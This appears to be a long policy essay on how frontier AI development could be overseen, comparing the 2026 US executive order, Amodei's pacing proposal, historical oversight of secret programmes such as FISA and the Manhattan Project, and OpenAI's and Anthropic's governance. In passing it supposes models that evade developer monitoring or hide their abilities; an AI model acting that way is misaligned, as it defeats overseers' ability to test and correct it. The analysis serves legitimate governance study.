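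The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' abilities in cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

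The order lacks much of the procedure described above. It has no list of possible decisions, no standard of proof and no penalty for a developer that releases a model anyway. One clause bars using that section to create a mandatory licence or permit. Another denies that the order gives anyone rights they can enforce against the government, so a developer gets no right of appeal from it. The 30 days are counted back from release to trusted partners, so the review never becomes due if a company keeps a model to itself.

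The trigger is also narrow, because the classified test measures only cyber abilities. A model could be very good at helping people design pathogens, or at evading its developer's monitoring, without being a covered model.

The order required the agencies to design the voluntary framework within 60 days. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the agencies finalised it in August but that the White House had not released it by September. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Conner asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

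A voluntary scheme can work like a licence if companies are afraid to refuse. VandeHei's report that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several models suggests that this scheme works that way at least sometimes. If so, it constrains companies somewhat as a licensing system would, but without the protections of one. A developer cannot easily contest a rejection if the criteria are secret, and the public cannot tell whether officials let a dangerous model through.

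There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions classified, since they could reveal software flaws or help developers train models to get a particular score. These reasons do not apply to the deadlines, the types of decision or the name of the official who hears complaints.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation for a much stronger system. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace development as a whole. He rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

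*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes a system in which a company would assess each frontier model when training or internal use began. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could then block a release or an internal training run. In September Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh calls the system close to a licence to train, because the agency could act without an imminent danger.

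The proposal would fill several gaps in the executive order. It applies to models that a company never intends to release, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary, secretive decisions. The developer would seem to bear most of the burden of proof, because it would have to show that its safeguards matched the model's abilities. How demanding this requirement was would depend largely on how the law defined "matching".

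The speed limit would instead require a company to wait after training a frontier model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days, as Parekh's companion article, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), notes. The wait ends whether or not anyone is satisfied with the model, so it protects the public only if someone tests the model during that time and can extend the wait if the results are bad. Two weeks may be enough to find obvious faults, but is unlikely to be enough to investigate and fix subtle ones.

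Anthropic's version is also voluntary, and applies to models the company thinks have advanced the frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies might therefore want a law that makes them all wait, which would keep their positions roughly the same, because a company that waits 90 days alone could lose most of its lead.

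On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published a plan for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh notes that the plan specifies no government role and no means of enforcement. Without those, a company that crossed a limit would answer only to its competitors and the public, who might not know it had done so.

The proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), which means that an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. The suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot.

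Sacks made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would have treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

A rough calculation supports him. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, performing 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price will fall as chips improve. But this objection applies to only one threshold, and a spending test like the one in SB 27 would avoid the problem by exempting any company that spends less than $1 billion a year.

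Some of Anthropic's critics want regulation but distrust the companies that would write it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. A rule can be sensible even if it benefits the company that wrote it, but that company's self-interest is a good reason to have others set the thresholds and check who gains from them.

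Under Amodei's plan, an agency would make the decisions instead of Anthropic judging itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he also wants to leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. A company that merely wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for those terms. The agency would depend on the largest developers for data and perhaps for staff, however, so it could still be captured by them later.

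*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability, under which courts punish companies whose products cause harm, to an approval regime. He later called the alarm about AI "a panic" in a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Liability needs no new agency and doesn't delay harmless work. But it works poorly for closed programmes, because victims have to discover which system harmed them, and a model that nobody sells may not count as a product. It also fails when the harm is too large for any company to pay for. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want liability in addition to regulation, which seems right for these cases.

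### How approval bodies fail

A regulator can be captured without bribery. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, had delegated much of the work of certifying aircraft to Boeing employees, and it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 without fully understanding a new flight-control system. Two crashes then killed 346 people. A 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's lack of openness and the agency's grossly insufficient oversight. An AI agency that relied on developers to run its tests would be in a similar position, but outsiders could find its failures harder to see than a plane crash.

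Officials can also use an approval body for political purposes. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA when it was ready to let people of all ages buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge found in 2013 that the decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. The judge could reach that conclusion because the FDA had recorded its scientific reasons and the people affected could sue. Under the unpublished AI framework, a company that lost approval because its chief executive had criticised the president might have no record to cite and no obvious place to complain.

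A body may lack the expertise to judge what it is asked to approve. The executive order gives the key decision to the NSA, whose skill in cryptography and computer security suits a cyber test. Its staff might not know whether a model could help a novice grow a virus, or whether it was hiding its abilities. An agency can hire specialists or borrow them from universities, but the people who know a closed system best usually work for its developer.

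Delay does harm even when the decision is right. The lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day review could delay businesses' access to new capabilities. Hospitals and banks, for example, could use a new model to find flaws in their own software. At the sixfold annual rate used earlier, algorithms become about 16 per cent more efficient in 30 days and 56 per cent in 90, so a foreign competitor that does not wait gains a real advantage. But a very short deadline can turn a review into a formality, especially as models become harder to test.

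The last failure is a gap in jurisdiction, where the body's legal powers do not cover the project in question. The EU's AI Act leaves a large gap of this kind because it exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Küsters thinks the Hugging Face break-in probably fell outside the reporting rules because of this exemption.

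The first of two main arguments against that reading is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked a real company. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An experiment that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment does not easily fit that definition, even if its effects were real.

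The second argument is that a company puts a system into service when it starts to use the system itself. This argument is stronger for a model that employees rely on every day than for a prototype under test. But a developer can reply that using a model to build its successor is still development. The Act's definition also refers to a company's own use "in the Union", which may not cover use by engineers in California. A company could therefore use a model for most of its research and still argue that it had not put the model into service.

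The research exemption has a sensible purpose, because a university should not need to satisfy a regulator before every experiment. Legislators could keep it for ordinary research and end it once a model passes a capability threshold or gains access to outside computers. But the Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a secret state project could remain outside the Act even if every court read the exemption narrowly.

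## How courts and legislatures oversaw earlier secret programmes

Governments have run secret projects beyond the reach of ordinary regulators before. During the Second World War, almost nobody in Congress knew that the United States was building the atomic bomb. The country later created a congressional committee to oversee atomic energy and a court to approve secret surveillance, and Britain gave judges a role in approving its ministers' surveillance warrants. These overseers had legal powers and access to secrets, but others often discovered what had gone wrong.

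### The Manhattan Project

On 28 December 1942 President Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants that would make material for a bomb. The plants were part of an investment that eventually exceeded $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Five men were mainly responsible for broad policy on uranium: the vice president, the secretary of war, the army's chief of staff and two scientific administrators.

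Only Congress can grant public money, so the army had to ask it to fund the Manhattan Project without explaining what the money was for. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (February 1945), Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, explained that some of the money came from the budget of the army's engineers and some from a fund vaguely named "Expediting Production". In closed sessions, he and the chief of staff told a House subcommittee, in general terms, that a secret project accounted for the large sums. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had spoken to the Speaker and other leaders "a year or so ago", when the project had already been running for more than a year. In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million through an innocuous clause, and only eight of its 531 members knew what it paid for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

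Other members could tell something was going on, because the project employed about 120,000 people and constituents talked. Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on wartime spending, planned a visit to the site in Washington State. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded him to drop the inquiry, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts. Congressman Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee that funded the army, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

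Congress had the formal power to stop the project by refusing to fund it, but the members who voted on the money had no basis for refusing. They asked about waste because it was the only subject they could hear about. Nobody objected when, two weeks before the memo, Patterson told another subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions.

Most members of Congress did not know about the bomb, so Congress also could not discuss the more important question of whether the project should change course. The United States had started the project largely because it feared a German bomb, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason.

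The Soviet Union, however, knew about the project from spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave a Soviet courier notes on the plutonium bomb in the same month that Engel was asking about roads and houses. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist, had begun passing secrets a few months earlier. Both men had clearance, so the rules that kept legislators out did not stop them. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. The public learned of the project when the United States bombed Hiroshima that August, and of Fuchs's spying after he confessed in 1950.

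Secrecy probably helped keep the project from Germany and Japan, and telling all 531 members of Congress could well have ended that, but this is no argument against telling a dozen. Even Patterson, who was putting Engel off, thought that a small, carefully chosen group could be trusted. He suggested sending two senators and two congressmen "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to see the main sites.

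### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war Congress oversaw the bomb programme much more closely. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, and required the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the programme, to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee had sole charge of all bills on civilian and military nuclear power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. From 1951, according to Power Magazine, three of its members also sat on the Senate's appropriations committee for atomic matters, though the House never gave up its control of the money in the same way.

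Unlike Engel, the committee heard secrets early, questioned officials who had a legal duty to answer, and could rewrite the commission's powers. It sometimes used its own powers to make the commission more careful. In 1956 the commission approved construction of a reactor near Detroit although its own safety advisers doubted that the reactor was safe, and it did not publish their report. The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, protested, and the next year Congress passed a law making the advisers' reports on reactors public. The reactor was built and partly melted down in 1966.

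The usual criticism of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is that it came to promote the programme it was meant to oversee. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied President Truman to go ahead. The committee also played a significant part in encouraging civilian uses of atomic energy, according to Stanford University's archive note *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*.

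This capture was unusual because the committee led the agency at least as often as it followed. Members became more important as the programme grew, and legislators who disliked nuclear power had little reason to seek a seat. Because the committee had sole jurisdiction, no other committee could build the knowledge to contradict it. By the early 1970s, some of the government's own engineers doubted that emergency cooling systems would stop a reactor from melting down. Outside scientists did more than the committee to publicise those doubts, at long public hearings that began in 1972.

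Other legislators also resented depending on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to a White House file in the Ford Library, Senator Stuart Symington introduced a bill in 1974 to ensure that the Senate got the nuclear information it needed to make decisions, and a companion bill would have required the committee to report to both houses. The same year, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into one agency that promoted nuclear power and another that regulated it. A 1977 law, available on govinfo, abolished the committee and reassigned its functions.

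In 2004 the 9/11 Commission proposed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies, because it thought the existing committees lacked "the power, influence and sustained capability" for the job (Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004)). That judgement is compatible with the charge that the joint committee promoted the atomic energy programme it oversaw. The joint committee had power and access that most overseers of secret programmes lack, but nobody with similar access could check it.

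### The surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that officials had spied on Americans because of their political views. The Chief Justice chooses its judges from the ordinary federal courts. Most surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence is illegal without the court's order.

Suppose the FBI wants to monitor someone it suspects of working for a foreign government. An agent sets out the facts, and a Justice Department lawyer uses them to draft an application. The government sends the court the draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and the court can ask questions or signal that it will refuse. The agent swears to the final version, and senior FBI and department officials sign it. The judge must decide whether there is *probable cause*, roughly a reasonable basis in fact, to believe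 that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed.

The target of an application to the surveillance court does not know about it, and ordinarily nobody argues on the target's behalf. Judges who approve normal police wiretaps also hear only one side, but a defendant may get to challenge the wiretap at trial. The Justice Department's inspector general told the Senate that surveillance court orders had not been subject to that later challenge (Horowitz, 2019, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*). The court relies instead on what it calls the government's "heightened duty of candor", an obligation to disclose facts that hurt the government's case.

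#### What the approval figures mean

The government filed 254 final applications with the court in 2025, of which 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and modified only eight of the orders, according to the Department of Justice (2026). These figures seem to support critics who have long called the court a rubber stamp, but weak applications may never reach the final stage. The courts' administrators also count proposals that the government dropped after learning that a judge would refuse them. The table gives their count for electronic surveillance and physical searches, with the 2024 column added up from the annual report of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

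| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, including dropped proposals | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Still pending at the end of the year | 1 | 0 |

By this count the judges changed or refused 26 per cent of the applications they decided in 2024 and 39 per cent in 2025. James Boasberg, a former judge on the court, told a privacy conference that it was not a rubber stamp and that about 20 per cent of applications were modified (Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*). A modification might shorten the surveillance, change the description of a target or add a reporting requirement. The 2024 and 2025 figures probably understate the judges' influence because they leave out cases in which a judge's questions led the government to add facts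 without changing the order it requested.

Even a very high approval rate would prove little by itself, because applicants learn what a judge will accept. Suppose an agency has 200 possible targets and good enough evidence against 100 of them. With a strict judge, it submits those 100 and five doubtful cases, and the judge approves 95 per cent. With a lax judge, it submits all 200, and the judge approves 198, or 99 per cent. The rates are similar, but the lax judge has approved 98 bad applications and the strict judge none. Frequent modifications don't show that oversight is working either, since a judge can work hard on an application whose facts are wrong. To find that out, somebody has to compare approved applications with the files behind them.

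#### Carter Page and the one-sided file

Horowitz made that comparison in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI applied four times to monitor him, and a different judge approved each application. Horowitz's team examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. It found seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and 17 across all four.

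FBI lawyers had thought the evidence against Page a "close call" until the bureau received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents were funding. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that cast serious doubt on the reports. The investigators did not pass this on to the Justice Department's lawyers, and three renewals went ahead without it. All four applications also left out that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about that relationship.

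Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence of intentional misconduct by the case agents, though he found their explanations unsatisfactory. This makes the case more worrying for anyone designing an overseer, because investigators can produce a misleading file without conspiring. People who believe their own case tend to notice what supports it. The judges could have refused or demanded more information, but nothing in front of them suggested what to ask. Using four judges did not help, since all four relied on the same investigators. The renewals, which should have been fresh checks, repeated old claims even as the evidence for them weakened.

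The government told the court about some of the errors in July 2018. The court learned of most of the others on 9 December 2019, more than three years after the first order, when it received the inspector general's report (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, 2019). The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause, according to a later document from the court. An obscure target's case would probably never have received such a thorough review.

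To check whether the Page case was an isolated one, the inspector general's office sampled 29 other applications. The FBI had broken its own accuracy rules in every one. Its officials then reported 209 errors to the court, four of which the Justice Department considered material, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). At least 183 of more than 7,000 applications over about five years had a missing or incomplete file of supporting evidence. The FBI had introduced these files in 2001, after the court complained about errors in 75 earlier applications.

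The FBI's acting general counsel argued that the department's review of these errors "should instill confidence", and Lawfare reports that reviewers often found the missing support elsewhere. Four material errors in 29 applications is a better record than the Page case. But checking that a file supports every sentence in an application does not show what the agent left out, and omissions were much of the problem in the Page case.

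#### The reforms

The court ordered the FBI to explain under oath how it would make its applications accurate. Horowitz recommended forms that require agents to list any information that undermines their case. These forms directly address the problem of omissions, but they still rely on agents to recognise such information and write it down.

Since 2015, Congress has normally required the court to appoint a *friend of the court*, an outside expert with a security clearance who can argue against the government, when an application raises a new or significant legal question. The court made seven such appointments in 2024. These experts help with disputes about the law, but they seldom see routine applications, and their role was not designed for investigating the facts. Only the government can appeal. Congress could try to give the experts a right of appeal, but they may lack the constitutional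 standing to use it because a ruling does not injure them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

The 2024 law also requires transcripts of the court's hearings and allows certain congressional leaders, or staff they choose, to attend. An April 2026 bill would have required the attorney general to replace the attendance rules with ones that "ensure the access" of these leaders (congress.wiki, 2026). Its drafters evidently thought the existing rules fell short.

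Expiry dates have given Congress more leverage because they make legislators reconsider a law, though they do not guarantee careful scrutiny. Under Section 702 of the surveillance law, the court approved whole programmes of foreign surveillance for up to a year at a time, instead of individual targets. Congress repeatedly gave the section an end date, and usually changed the rules when it renewed it. The section expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under existing court orders may continue until those orders run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in November two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing to renew it before the newly elected Congress took office.

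### The British double lock

Britain used to let ministers approve most surveillance warrants for its intelligence agencies without a judge. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the most intrusive powers need approval from a minister and then from a judicial commissioner, an arrangement known as the *double lock* (Parallel Parliament's *Monday 31st March 2025* (2025)). The commissioners are serving or retired senior judges. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to decide. An urgent warrant can take effect before a commissioner has reviewed it, but the review must take place within three working days.

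The two approvals are supposed to serve different purposes. A minister answers to Parliament and can judge whether an operation is worth its political risk, while a commissioner can refuse without fear of losing office. The commissioner's office, IPCO, also inspects agencies afterwards, which the American surveillance court is not set up to do.

Public bodies obtained just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023, and IPCO carried out 386 inspections, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*. The authorisations figure covers every kind of power, including requests for communications data such as who called whom, so it is weak evidence about the double lock. For the more intrusive powers, IPCO reports that commissioners refused few applications, and it attributes this to careful preparation and rigorous review. That may be right, but a lax system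 would also refuse few applications. In 2019, however, commissioners refused several police applications to hack into devices under *thematic* warrants, which cover a group of targets instead of one.

Critics such as the civil liberties group Liberty objected from the start that the second lock, the commissioners' review of the minister's decision, was too weak. The Act requires commissioners to use the principles that courts apply to government decisions generally. A judge applying those principles often asks whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, and may let it stand even when they would have decided differently. The commissioners responded in 2018 that they would apply a stricter test than reasonableness alone where fundamental rights were at stake.

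A more serious weakness is that the ministers and commissioners who approve warrants can both depend on the same assurances. In early 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office that it had been keeping intercepted data on a computer system without the safeguards required by law. People inside MI5 had known about problems for years, while ministers and then commissioners approved warrants believing that the safeguards worked. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries. The commissioners had the power to refuse the warrants, but they did not know they had reason to until MI5 told them about the problems.

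Inspectors can more easily catch faults that appear in the paperwork than false statements by an agency. They found, for example, that the Home Office had made an error over the signing of out-of-hours warrants in 2021 (IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers*). But it was a BBC journalist's recording that exposed MI5's false evidence to the High Court and the surveillance tribunal about an informant known as Agent X. IPCO announced in September 2025 that the prime minister had directed the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to find out how this had happened. The case did not involve the double lock, but the courts had made the same mistake of trusting the agency's account of its own conduct.

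### What carries over to AI

An AI developer applying for approval would be in much the same position as the FBI in the Page case. It would know about every test it had run and choose which to present. Its staff could sincerely believe that the model was safe and blame unfavourable results on flaws in the test. If several agencies had to approve a model but all read the same safety report, they would add little more protection than the four judges did. Horowitz's remedy could be applied to AI fairly easily. A regulator could require a developer to list every test it had run, including abandoned ones, and explain any result that counted against approval. An inspector could then compare a random sample of approved applications with the raw records.

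AI's faster pace makes such checks more urgent. Page's surveillance had been over for about two years when most of the errors came out. At the rates of algorithmic progress described earlier, an audit that late would describe a system several generations old. A warrant's target remains the same person throughout its 90 days, but a model may change within a week, so an AI overseer would need to sample records during the approved work.

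Private ownership removes some of the old controls. Congress could in principle have cut off the Manhattan Project's money, but it cannot do the same to a company that raises billions from investors. Horowitz could examine a million documents because, as an inspector general, he had a legal right to see his own department's records. No American official has similar ongoing access to an AI company's files, and granting it would require a new law. In other respects a company is easier to oversee than a wartime ministry, because it cannot classify its own work or make talking about it a crime, although it can sue employees who break confidentiality agreements.

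The technical knowledge an overseer needs is probably the hardest part to copy. Judges on the surveillance court assess whether facts amount to probable cause, which is close to their ordinary work, but judging whether a test would have revealed a model's dangerous abilities would be unfamiliar to them. IPCO has a standing Technology Advisory Panel, whose work is described in the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*, and an AI court or committee could have something similar. The Joint Committee instead built up its own expertise over three decades, with members such as Bourke Hickenlooper serving for more than twenty years. An AI committee could not wait that long, and it would also have to find experts who had no stake in the technology's growth.

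## Developers trusted to act in the public interest

Courts, committees and approval bodies are outside the developer and depend on it for facts. Another approach is to choose carefully who builds the AI. A *public-interest developer* has an owner, charter or governors that require it to put the public's interest before profit or factional advantage. The governors, usually directors or trustees, have a right to inspect the organisation, so they could stop a dangerous project that no regulator has heard of. This makes the approach attractive for secret programmes, which outsiders know least about.

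Relying on a developer to act in the public interest makes sense only if three conditions are met. Governors with public duties must make different decisions from governors who answer to investors. Those decisions must survive pressure from staff, investors and governments. Outsiders must also be able to tell that the first two conditions are met, since any company can describe itself as public-spirited.

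Developers have tried three legal forms: a company controlled by a nonprofit, a *public benefit corporation* with some directors chosen by an independent trust, and a laboratory funded by a government. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

| | OpenAI (nonprofit control) | Anthropic (trust and founders) | Swiss AI Initiative (public funding) |
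|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the governors | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and the foundation's directors choose their own successors | The trust elects four of seven directors, the founders' share decides the other three, and trustees choose trustees | The Swiss government appoints the presidents of the two universities in charge |
| Who can dismiss them | The foundation | The trust for its four directors, the general shareholder vote for the rest | The Swiss government |
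| Who owns the assets | The company, in which the foundation holds 26% and investors and staff the rest | The company, whose shareholders include founders, staff, Amazon and Google | The universities and the Swiss state |
| Who can sue over the public duty | Two state attorneys general, and shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Mainly people whom an official decision directly affects |

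### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. To raise money, it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The board's main duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

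On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

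The directors had every legal power they needed. But if the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled an almost empty company while its former staff built the same technology at Microsoft. A regulator with authority over every developer would not have had this problem, because its authority would have covered their new employer too.

A review that OpenAI commissioned found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute the details. It would therefore be a mistake to read the episode as a failed attempt to stop a dangerous model. It is good evidence about whether governors can withstand pressure, but not about whether they would recognise a dangerous system. The directors also explained themselves badly. Employees might have reacted differently to a specific accusation, though with so much money involved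 I would not count on it.

### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce a charity's duties in court. In the restructuring completed that October, the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit kept control.

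According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's agreement with California lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the company. It also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The 2023 board had no veto this specific.

However, the committee's power is clearest over releases. If OpenAI used a model only in-house, the committee would have to rely on its broader power over safety procedures, whose extent is less clear. Normally, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can correct a bad decision only if it learns of it in time and is willing to overrule it.

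Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals did, but that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation itself could also lose a great deal of money by halting an important release, because its 26 per cent stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

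The attorneys general did more than anyone on the inside to keep the nonprofit in control. This is encouraging about charity law, but it weakens the case for trusting developers, because the developer kept to its duty when outsiders with the power to sue took an interest. The attorneys general are also unlikely to notice a dangerous model. A state lawyer can prove that a developer broke a promise about who appoints directors, but not that it designed a test for deception badly.

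### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter, according to *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus Anthropic filed before its shares began trading in November 2026.

Delaware law makes this duty easy to satisfy. A balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares. Someone harmed by a model might have other claims against Anthropic but could not sue over the balance. The law therefore permits directors to put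 safety before profit but puts little pressure on them to do so.

So it matters who chooses the directors. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of them, and gave it a special class of share. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), the trustees could at first elect one director out of five, rising to three as time passed or the company raised money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that they can now elect four out of seven, although one of the four seats requires additional approval.

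The seven founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and decides the other three seats. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 per cent, so they lose every vote on which the founders are united. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

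This protects Anthropic well against a hostile investor. A fund that bought every share on the market still could not elect a board that would cut safety spending. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company by Zinner's figures, hold shares without general votes. The protection is weaker against the founders, who run the company and helped select the first trustees. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders receive shares with votes on a few matters, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as tie-breakers.

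In early October 2026, the trust also lacked the board majority it was entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that the trustees had filled only three of their four seats. The fourth had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Nothing suggests that this affected a safety decision, but it is odd to leave a safeguard meant for emergencies weakened in this way.

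Anthropic (2026) calls the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to give a worrying model control of its research computers, they would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them and wait for the new ones to act. The charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Internal use of a model is harder to spot than a transfer and can begin in an afternoon.

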